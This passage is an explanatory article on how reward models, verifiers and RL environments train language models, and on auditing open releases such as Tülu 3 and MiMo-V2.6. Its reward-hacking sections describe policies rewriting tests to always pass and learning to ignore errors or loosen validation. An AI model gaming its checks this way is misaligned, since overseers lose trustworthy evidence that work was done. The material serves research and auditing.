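# Publishing reward models, verifiers and reinforcement learning environments with open models

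## How a reward signal trains a language model

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Some developers also release the practice tasks they used for reinforcement learning, and the reward models and checking programs that scored the model's answers. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model writes its own answers and the scores determine which kinds of answer become more likely. Outsiders can use these components to see what the developer rewarded and where the scoring went wrong, or to train a different model for their own aims. Both uses depend on how training turns a score into a change in the weights.

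Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. In pre-training, the developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning then gives the model a number for each output it produces, instead of text to imitate.

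### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as something that chooses outputs. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool use. In the online textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert summarizes the procedure as a cycle of sampling several answers to several questions, adjusting the weights to make correct answers more likely, and repeating with the same questions.

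The training code adjusts the weights with a gradient step. For each rollout, it computes a small change to the weights that would make that exact sequence of tokens more probable, multiplies the change by a number derived from the score, and applies it. The rollout becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Nothing else from the scoring affects the weights, so the same score produces the same update whether it came from a careful reader or a bug in a test script.

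Scores alone can greatly improve a language model's accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a forerunner called R1-Zero that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with no training on example answers in between. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and simple rules scored each response on whether the final answer was right and whether it kept to the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

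### Scores learned from preferences

Much of what people want from a language model, such as a clear explanation of opportunity cost, can't be checked against a correct answer. But people can read two explanations and pick the better one. A reward model is trained on many such choices to give any single response a score.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has some underlying quality r, and that

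P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the formula predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to fit such a model. The developer takes a fine-tuned language model, adds a final layer that outputs one number, and trains it to minimise −log P for the labeller's choice. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B. In the second case, the resulting update moves the two scores closer together.

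The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change any prediction, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

People's preferences also don't fully meet the formula's assumptions. *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on the foundations of the method, notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, have several dimensions that the score reduces to one, and can be intransitive when the choice is complex. Intransitive preferences make an exact fit impossible. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices, so training produces a compromise that nobody chose.

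The preferences can also come from a model instead of people. To train the reward model that scored helpfulness in R1, DeepSeek's researchers used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers. They ran each comparison four times with the order shuffled and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough gap between the two answers. They also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour longer ones. They trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled safe or unsafe. Other developers use a generative reward model, which writes out a judgment before it scores or ranks answers.

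### Verifiers, judges and environments

Some tasks have an answer key, or something close to it. A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an output meets a stated criterion, and training a model against one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, with the final answer in a box. A few lines of code extract the boxed answer and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The code ignores the working, so a muddled derivation that ends in 77 still gets a reward of 1. A policy that writes "seventy-seven" in the box has the right answer but may well get 0.

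Now suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of the sum that a ten-year-old could follow. Comparing strings can't show whether a response succeeds. A developer might train a reward model to score the responses, or use a judge, which is an ordinary language model prompted to score outputs. The prompt often includes a written rubric (for example, one point for saying why 1 is not on the list). A judge needs no training of its own, but its behaviour depends on the rubric, the rest of the prompt and the particular model used. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that any release should include all three, because otherwise an apparent gain may only reflect a better fit to one judge's preferences.

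Training a model to fix bugs requires more components. For example, a Fibonacci function in a small code repository might start from the wrong value, so that fib(10) returns 89 instead of 55. The policy has to open files, find the fault, edit the code and perhaps run it. This requires a task description, a working copy of the repository, a set of tools and a way to score the result, which together make up an environment. The scoring could use unit tests, short programs that run the repaired function and check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. These tests are a verifier, which is one part of the environment. A function that only stored the three expected values would also pass them.

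Lambert and colleagues, who coined the term RLVR, earlier called it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The bug-fixing case also shows why they dropped that name. There are many correct ways to repair the function, so there is no single true answer to match against, but a test can still check the result.

Real training runs combine these components. In R1's second reinforcement learning stage, the reward was the sum of rule-based scores for reasoning problems, reward-model scores for general requests, format scores, and a bonus for the share of the model's reasoning written in the target language. DeepSeek's researchers kept the language bonus even though it slightly lowered performance, because it made the reasoning easier to read.

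### One update by hand

Algorithms differ in how they use scores to update the model's weights. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout's score with the scores of other rollouts on the same prompt.

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the prime-number sum, and only one of them reaches 77. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation:

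- the correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73
- each wrong rollout gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The advantages sum to zero. With a single score at the end of the answer, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so training makes a sound intermediate step in a failed attempt less likely and an irrelevant phrase in the successful attempt more likely. GRPO also clips the update, which limits the incentive to change a token's probability by a large amount at once.

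If all four rollouts had scored 1, or all four 0, every reward would equal the mean and the group would provide no training signal. A verifier therefore affects training only on prompts that the current policy sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. The set of such prompts depends on the policy as much as on the verifier.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how strongly each group of answers affects the policy. In a group of eight with one success, the division multiplies every advantage by about 3, while in a group split four and four it multiplies them by 2. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and identifies a second bias in the original formula, which averages the update over the length of each response. The per-token penalty for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is a tenth of that for a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so the formula penalizes long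 wrong answers too lightly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and fixes the length averaging. The four rollouts above would then get advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer got the same score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that all three methods amount to different treatments of the group's standard deviation. Two developers using the same verifiers and prompts could therefore still give different weight to each problem in training.

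### The pull toward the starting model

A policy that chased reward without restraint could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reason for holding it back: a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what it learned from. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The policy is then supposed to maximise

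average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is

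policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

If the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0, then with β = 0.5 the better answer becomes e^2, or 7.39, times as likely as the other. Its probability is therefore 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. Raising that to 100% would increase the expected reward, but the penalty would increase more, so the objective would fall from 0.72 to 0.65. The better answer's probability is above 99.99% with β = 0.1 and only 55% with β = 5.

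The optimum also depends on the reference model. If the reference model had given the better answer only 1% of the time, then with β back at 0.5 the optimal policy would give it about 7% of the time. The optimal policy never gives an answer that the reference model never gives, whatever its reward. The same reward model will therefore generally produce different policies from different starting models.

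In practice, training stops short of this optimum, and the reference model may change along the way. DeepSeek's researchers used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. For a run like that, the formula describes a pull toward a changing reference model, so it does not relate the final model to the original one in any simple way.

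### The implicit reward, and why DPO has no reward model

The solution also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term, the implicit reward, measures how much training raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Anyone who has both models and β can compute it. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer to that prompt. In the worked example, the implicit rewards are 0.28 for the better answer and −0.72 for the worse one. They differ by 1, as the original rewards do, and the second term is 0.72. Rewards of 101 and 100 would have produced the same policy.

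Rafailov and colleagues turned this into a training method, direct preference optimisation or DPO. They put the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of r. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so the unknown constant cancels, and what remains is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(policy(A) / reference(A)) − β log(policy(B) / reference(B)))

Every quantity on the right-hand side comes from the policy or the reference model, so the developer can adjust the policy until it predicts the labellers' choices, without fitting a reward model or sampling rollouts during training.

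A developer who used only DPO never trained a separate reward model, but can publish the preference pairs, the reference checkpoint and the value of β instead. Outsiders can then use the checkpoint and β to compute the implicit reward for any answer, and the pairs to see which judgments that reward came from.

### Reward hacking

All of these scores are stand-ins for what the developer wants. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

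Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small example in *Countdown-Code*. The policy must combine a given set of numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. It writes its expression in one file, and a second file holds the test, but the policy can edit both. It can therefore rewrite the test to always return True and collect the reward without solving the problem. They count a rollout as a hack when the test passes (the proxy reward is 1) but the arithmetic is wrong (the true reward is 0).

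The group-relative update treats a hack the same as a correct solution with the same reward. If three honest attempts fail and the fourth rewrites the test, the rewards are again one 1 and three 0s, and the hack gets the advantage of 1.73. *Kevin* (2025), on training models to write code for graphics processors, explains that when a task is too hard for the model, the hacked answers are probably the only ones with any reward, and normalisation reinforces them disproportionately.

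In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They defined it by the outcome of training as a whole, in which optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they prove that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. No useful proxy is therefore safe against every possible policy. Experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary training reaches policies that raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, because the theorem does not cover this.

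Reward hacking is also narrower than reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes as a general tendency for a model to base its behaviour on its beliefs about what earns reward. A model may learn to overwrite one kind of test file without having this tendency.

### What the final weights leave open

Suppose an auditor has only a model's final weights and finds that it gives one of two answers 88% of the time. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, a reward gap of 1 with β = 0.5 would produce this result, and so would a gap of 2 with β = 1. The result could also occur with no reward at all if the reference model already gave that answer 88% of the time. The auditor would need the reference checkpoint to rule out the third explanation and β to tell the first two apart.

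Even a perfect estimate of the total reward would not show its parts. R1's reward was a sum whose parts changed during training. DeepSeek's researchers added the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage, because they found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. Tidy formatting in such a model might come from the format rule, the helpfulness reward model, or earlier fine-tuning examples. Khalifa and colleagues found that even test-tampering can start in fine-tuning data and resurface during reinforcement learning.

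The habit may also have arisen even if no scoring rule rewarded it. If the one successful rollout in a group also flatters the user, the flattery gets the same 1.73 as the arithmetic. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives an exact rule for traits that can be read off the output. The change in a trait's average level after an update equals the covariance between how much of the trait each output shows and the factor by which the update multiplied that output's probability. A trait that correlates with high reward will therefore increase, even if no scoring rule measures it.

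Knowing which algorithm a developer used reveals little about what the developer rewarded. Li and colleagues point out that the same training recipe can be used with different pools of prompts and different verifiers, and "we used GRPO" is compatible with nearly any target. To find out what was rewarded, an auditor needs the scoring components themselves, the prompts they scored, the weight of each component in the total reward, and the checkpoint from which training began.

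## What developers have released and how to check that it is complete

Developers call a release "open" whether it contains only the final weights or nearly everything the training run used. An auditor therefore starts by listing what the run needed and comparing that list with what anyone can download.

### The inventory

| Item | What to look for | What its absence prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Weights, and the preference pairs behind them | Scoring new answers as the developer did, or finding which judgments a score came from |
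| Verifier | Code and dependencies, at the version the run used | Measuring how often it passes wrong answers or fails right ones |
| Tasks | Prompts and reference answers | Knowing what the model practised on, and scoring any answer that needs a key |
| Container images | The files and software that each task starts from | Running agent tasks at all, or getting the same test results |
| Judge | Model, prompt and rubric | Reproducing any score that the judge gave |
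| Reward weights | The formula and numbers that combine the scores, and each task type's share of training | Telling which reward won when two of them conflicted |
| Checkpoints | The model just before and just after reinforcement learning | Separating the effects of reinforcement learning from those of earlier training |
| Reward logs | Individual rollouts with their scores | Seeing which outputs the run reinforced |

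An auditor who has every scorer but not the reward weights may be unable to tell which answers training favoured. Suppose a developer adds a correctness score to a style score. A correct but clumsy answer gets 1 for correctness and 0.2 for style, and a wrong but polished one gets 0 and 0.9. With equal weights, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so training favours the correct answer. If the style score counts double, the totals are 1.4 and 1.8, so training favours the wrong one.

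The mixture of tasks can also change during a run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on 147 environments, most of which its developers built themselves. They added many of the open ones partway through the run, as other groups published them. An auditor could not tell from a list of environments alone which ones were used early in training.

Agent tasks need more files than maths problems. *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post by the training infrastructure provider Prime Intellect, shows a workable format for software tasks. Each task includes the repository state the policy starts from, the tests that score the result and a reference fix. Training does not require the reference fix, but an auditor needs it to confirm that the verifier accepts at least one correct solution.

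The inventory should also cover the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives scores for one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, under seven harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, the model solved 36.4% of tasks under one harness and 60.6% under another. GRPO learns only from groups in which some rollouts do better than others, so a harness change that shifts scores this much would also change which tasks provide a training signal.

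Search tasks have a similar gap. Most of those in Prime Intellect's collection include only questions and scoring, so users supply their own search tool. Two people who train on the same questions may therefore give their models quite different evidence. BrowseComp-Plus is the exception, with a fixed set of 100,195 web documents and a tool for searching them.

Reward logs are the easiest item for developers to replace with something weaker, such as a chart of average reward. The chart shows whether the score rose, but an auditor needs individual rollouts to see what the model was rewarded for. An auditor can also check that the release is complete by scoring logged rollouts again with the published components and comparing the new scores with the logged ones. If they consistently differ, something is missing or has changed since the run.

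### What developers count as an environment

Developers' environment counts are hard to compare because some count each task as an environment and others count each set of tasks. Prime Intellect advertises more than 365,000 environments, which are individual tasks grouped into 23 sets. *Avalon-M1* reports training on 147 environments containing 2,201,439 tasks. Counted that way, Prime Intellect's collection has about 23 environments.

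Readers also can't tell from a dataset's name alone which tasks it contains. Prime Intellect's staff tested several public datasets and re-uploaded smaller versions without the tasks that failed. They cut SWE-rebench V2 from 32,079 tasks to 6,275, and the training portion of Multi-SWE from 4,703 to 2,232. A developer who writes "we trained on SWE-rebench V2" could mean either version. The 365,000 total includes all 32,079 tasks, although Prime Intellect's software loads the smaller version by default. The total also includes benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, that researchers normally keep for testing.

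*Avalon-M1* describes plans to release "hardened versions of popular open environments". This suggests that the developers used altered copies in their own run, in which case the public originals would be a poor guide to what the model could exploit.

Prime Intellect's collection is a partial release, but the company discloses the gaps, so auditors can plan around them. The re-uploads keep a record of every dropped task, which lets outsiders check the exclusions. Prime Intellect's staff also say that some datasets have not yet been validated, and that running the reference fix can't reveal tests that would reject other correct fixes.

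### Releases from 2024 to 2026

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, set an early standard in 2024 with Tülu 3, the release for which Lambert and colleagues coined the term RLVR. It included prompts, verifier code, preference data, a reward model and checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In the final stage of training, only the verifiers supplied reward. The reward model provided the starting weights for a value model, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The reward model's preferences therefore explain little of any habit that Tülu 3 picked up in that stage.

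Ai2's OLMo 3 (2025) extended the approach to a fully open base model and a wider set of tasks, including general chat. A judge model scores the chat answers, so reproducing those rewards requires running the same judge as well as the published code.

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano in the same year, along with the weights of a generative reward model. It packaged the training environments for NeMo Gym, its library for running them. NVIDIA committed to publishing the data it had the right to redistribute. The release may therefore omit some of the tasks the model trained on, and an auditor should compare the published tasks with the technical report's description of the training mixture.

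Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3, also from 2025, on an open base model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. INTELLECT-3's training environments are on the Environments Hub, a public registry that anyone can upload to. Entries can change after a training run ends, so an auditor needs the exact version that the run used.

TMax (2026), from Ai2 and the University of Washington, provides tasks that a model solves by typing commands in a terminal. Prime Intellect started all 14,600 TMax sandboxes and found that each set up correctly. This shows the containers work, but a task can start correctly and still be impossible to solve.

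By contrast, Xiaomi released little more than the weights of MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *MiMo* entry records downloadable weights under the permissive MIT licence and only a high-level description of the training data. The missing components would be unusually hard to guess. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi first trained specialist models, some of them through large-scale reinforcement learning, and then used them as teachers for the final model. To reproduce the training, an outsider would need both the teachers and the rewards used to train them.

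| Release | Published tasks | Published scoring | Published checkpoints | What an auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Maths and instruction-following prompts with answers or constraints | Verifier code, reward model, preference pairs | Before and after reinforcement learning | Logged rollouts |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Maths, code, instruction-following and chat prompts | Verifier code, judge prompts, preference pairs | Before and after reinforcement learning | A running copy of the judge |
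| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | NeMo Gym environments | Generative reward model, verifiers | Base and final models | Any tasks NVIDIA could not redistribute |
| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | Environments Hub entries for maths, code, science and agent tasks | Scoring code inside each environment | Public base model and final model | The version of each environment used in the run |
| TMax (2026) | 14,600 terminal tasks | Scoring for each task | Users choose a starting model | Evidence that each task has a solution |
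| MiMo-V2.6 (2026) | About 7,000 tasks in four domains | Tests, rule checks, rubric-based judging, visual grading | Two large models after reinforcement learning, one small model before it | The production graders, the production task list and the large models' starting checkpoints |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2025) | None | None | Base and final models | Every reward component, and the teachers |

### MiMo-V2.6: the run and the release

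The MiMo-V2.6 release is large and useful, but it leaves out most of what was used to score the main models. *MiMo-V2.6* covers three models. Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, Flash has 310 billion, and MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B has 9 billion. Xiaomi made the 9B model by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 77.4 billion tokens of MiMo-generated data.

Pro and Flash went through the expensive training. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, or 25,088 rollouts. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reports 30 steps in under six days and about 750,000 rollouts, which matches 30 × 25,088 for a single model. The article reports a cost of $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash. Pro's cost works out to roughly $3.50 for each rollout that reached training. Grading took 12.7% of Pro's budget, or about $330,000.

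Xiaomi's researchers used the published environments in a different experiment, in which they trained the 9B model with GRPO, with separate runs for each domain. Section 7 of Xiaomi's report presents the environments together with the 9B model, a training framework and a small harness. The researchers do not state that Pro or Flash trained on these tasks. The table compares the production run with the release.

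| Domain | Share of production training | Production scoring | Released tasks | Released verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 68% | Tests, plus rubrics or a grader agent | About 3,000, software engineering | Executable tests |
| Visual design | 13% | Rubrics, comparisons within a group, image similarity | About 2,000, web development | Visual grading |
| General tool use | 12% | Code checks and rubric items, with a MiMo model as judge | About 1,000, knowledge work | Rubric-based judging |
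| Cybersecurity | 4% | Rule matching on the type and location of a crash | About 1,000, vulnerability reproduction | Rule checks |
| Context following | 3% | Not described | None | None |

Coding made up 68% of the production mixture but about 43% of the released tasks, while cybersecurity made up 4% and about 14%, respectively. The production coding share included competitive programming, which the released coding set does not list. The training resources also include about 1,000 tasks in music generation, a category that does not appear in the production mixture.

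The release is also small compared with the training run, which used 1,568 prompts in each of 30 steps, or 47,040 counting repeats. If Pro had trained only on the 7,000 released tasks, each would have appeared almost seven times on average. Xiaomi doesn't say how often prompts repeated, so the number of production tasks is unknown.

#### The missing graders

The scoring gap matters most for coding. In production, for some tasks that the model usually solved, Xiaomi multiplied the test result by two rubric scores, one for the quality of the code and one for how the model had worked. Suppose one passing patch has rubric scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has 0.5 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.72 and 0.30. If the reward came from the tests alone, both patches would get 1, and a group in which every patch passed would have no effect on the policy.

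For the remaining coding tasks, a grader agent compared all the rollouts in a group and shifted credit toward the better patches among those that passed. If two of four rollouts pass, subtracting the mean reward gives each passing rollout an advantage of 0.5 and each failing one −0.5. If the grader then gives the first passing patch a quality factor of 1 and the second a factor of 0.5, Xiaomi's formula changes their advantages to 0.67 and 0.33. Training then reinforces the first patch twice as strongly as the second, even though both passed the same tests.

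Xiaomi's researchers left this grader out of smaller coding-only runs of Flash. Rollouts quickly grew longer, and the gains in pass rate became hard to sustain. The policies also learned habits that help a patch pass its tests but make the code worse, such as ignoring errors and loosening validation checks. Someone who trains a model on the released tests alone might see the same habits. These results don't show that Xiaomi's production reward encouraged the habits in Pro, because the production grader worked against them.

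Xiaomi's list of released items does not include the grader agent. The report gives formulas for the credit shift, for a penalty on long successful rollouts and for penalties on malformed tool calls. Most settings in these formulas appear as symbols, without the values used in the run. An auditor could look for the values in the published training framework, but any defaults there may be from the 9B experiments.

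Cybersecurity is probably the domain where the released verifier most closely matches the production one. The production verifier used string comparison to check that an input caused a crash of the right type in the right place, and rejected any input that didn't. The released verifier also uses rule checks, which an outsider can run without a model, but it would still need to be confirmed that the code is identical.

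#### Checkpoints and logs

The published checkpoints are incomplete. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on the model-hosting site Hugging Face at first listed three models: Pro-RL, Flash-RL and the 9B model. For Pro and Flash, an auditor gets the weights after reinforcement learning but not the checkpoints from before it. The 9B checkpoint is the starting point for reinforcement learning, and the collection did not list the trained versions.

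After reinforcement learning, Xiaomi put the large models, Pro and Flash, through another stage in which they learned from several teacher models, some of which had trained only on example answers. The names on Hugging Face suggest that the published weights come from before that stage, but names alone don't prove it. An auditor should confirm which stage the weights come from before comparing them with the final benchmark scores in *MiMo-V2.6*.

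Xiaomi was unusually open about the progress of the run. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) reported that the company showed the training of both models on a public page. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *小米MiMo-V2.6公开强化学习训练进展* that the page displayed progress, token use, cost, sample counts and several internal metrics. These figures help confirm the scale and stability of the run, but they can't show which rollouts received high rewards, or why.

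#### How far the released environments stand in for the production ones

Executable tests and rule checks cover about 4,000 of the released tasks. The other roughly 3,000 depend on rubric-based judging or visual grading, which normally require a model. In production, Xiaomi judged general tasks with its own fine-tuned MiMo-V2.6 model, but the collection did not list that checkpoint. Section 7 does not name the judge for the 9B experiments. Using a different judge changes the reward, even with the same rubric.

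The released environments work for training. The 9B model improved on all 11 reported evaluations after reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 61.1% to 66.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 31.3 to 47.0 on Xiaomi's small cybersecurity benchmark. Outsiders can repeat the SWE-bench test, but they cannot check the cybersecurity result or the only visual evaluation, because both use internal benchmarks.

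Xiaomi has therefore published environments like those used for Pro and Flash, with shared task families, general types of verifier and a similar approach to harnesses. Researchers can use them to study how such environments train a small model, or to look for weaknesses that the production versions might share, but not to work out what behaviour Pro's training rewarded. A flaw in a released task may not have existed in the production version. For example, Xiaomi's researchers describe removing later commits from each repository's Git history. If a released copy still contained those commits, that would not prove that the production copy did.

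Other developers have already used the release. *Avalon-M1* lists both the MiMo-V2.6 environments and TMax among its training sources. Those environments give an auditor of Avalon-M1 direct evidence of what the model was trained on, subject to any changes its developers made. The released files can therefore be better evidence about a model trained elsewhere than about the flagship model released with them.

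### What the openness standards ask for

None of the main openness standards lists reward models, verifiers or environments as separate requirements. An auditor has to fit them into broader categories, and some fit badly.

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition (2024) requires the model's parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Verifier code plausibly counts as training code, and prompts as training data. A reward model is harder to place because its weights are not part of the finished model. One could argue that nobody can build an equivalent system without it, or that a full description of the preference data is enough, and the definition doesn't clearly settle this. The definition also lets developers describe data that they cannot share,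 so a release could qualify with some of its tasks missing.

The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires the final model weights and documentation, the middle adds code for training and evaluation, and the highest adds the training datasets. A developer aiming for the highest class would have good reason to publish preference pairs and task prompts. The framework gives much less guidance on a judge's rubric, a container image or the weight given to each reward.

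The European Open Source AI Index comes closer to the distinction an auditor needs, because it records data for the base model separately from data for the end model. Reinforcement learning tasks would fall under end-model data, but that field also covers fine-tuning examples and preference pairs. Its grade therefore doesn't show whether the tasks were released with a way to score attempts at them.

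## Examining a released reward model for what it prefers

Anyone with a reward model's weights can score any answer to any prompt. Many published reward models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and run on a single graphics card, so running thousands of trials takes little compute. An auditor should first check that the model is loaded correctly, because a loading mistake can look like a strange preference.

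### Reproducing the published scores

A reward model needs a conversation in the same format as its training data, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. If an auditor omits the markers, cuts off long answers or reads the score at the wrong token, the model still returns plausible numbers. Rerunning a benchmark the developer reported usually exposes the mistake.

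*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely applicable benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and it passes if the right answer scores highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter u), maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. A tie is a question with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For ties, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps among the right ones.

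For example, Ai2's 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct has a published average of 72.8, with 44.4 on precise instructions and 90.7 on staying on topic. An auditor should get nearly the same figure in each domain. Scoring involves no random sampling, so a gap of several points means the set-up or the weights differ.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The next test uses preference pairs from outside the reward model's training data. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answer people chose gets the higher score, and guessing gives 50%. If the developer published the training pairs, the auditor can also remove test pairs whose prompts closely resemble those in the training data.

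People's choices are noisy, so perfect accuracy is not a sensible target. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) simulated noisy labels by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to a large reward model's scores. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% contradicted the scores, so even the large model would be only about 66% accurate on the full set. Checking the predicted probabilities is therefore useful too. Among pairs where the score gap implies a 70% preference, people should choose the higher-scoring answer about 70% of the time.

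High accuracy also doesn't guarantee good results in training. Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers. They then trained the same policy against 17 reward models using PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Above a fairly low threshold, benchmark scores no longer predicted how good the trained policy would be, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

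Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, or when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of reusing its weights. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

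### Changing one feature at a time

Accuracy measures how often the reward model is right, but not which features of an answer change the score. A matched pair of answers isolates one feature by keeping everything else as similar as possible.

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1.4 to a 60-word answer to the prompt "Explain opportunity cost." The auditor adds several sentences that only repeat the explanation, and the padded answer scores 2.2. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) = 0.69, so the reward model predicts that people would choose the padded answer 69% of the time. Since the content is equal, a reward model unaffected by length would predict 50%.

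The auditor can judge whether 0.8 is large by comparing it with the effect of a change that should matter, such as correcting a factual error. If the correction raises the score by only 0.5, a padded wrong answer will outscore a short correct one.

The conversion to a probability works only if the scores are still on the scale that the Bradley–Terry loss produced. Scales vary widely between releases. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored the same one-token answers with ten open reward models, and the variance of each model's scores ranged from less than 0.001 to about 12. If a developer has rescaled the output, the auditor can instead divide the difference in scores by the standard deviation of scores for ordinary answers to the same prompt.

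#### How many pairs

The score difference for one pair might reflect a quirk of its wording, so the auditor needs an average over many prompts. The 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the score differences and n is the number of pairs. If s is 1.5, 100 pairs give a margin of about 0.3, which is small enough to distinguish an average effect of 0.8 from zero. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 takes about 860 pairs.

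If the reward model prefers the padded answer in 60% of 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the result barely differs from a coin toss. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about 3 points. A hundred pairs per feature is therefore a reasonable first pass, but claims about small effects need closer to a thousand. The pairs should come from different prompts, because ten rewrites of one answer are not independent tests. An auditor who tests 20 features at the usual 95% level should also expect about one false alarm.

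#### Which features to change

| Feature | The two answers | Result that suggests a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The same points, with and without repetition | Padding raises the score, or a longer correct answer loses to a short wrong one |
| Lists | The same sentences as prose and as bullet points | Lists win even where readers prefer prose |
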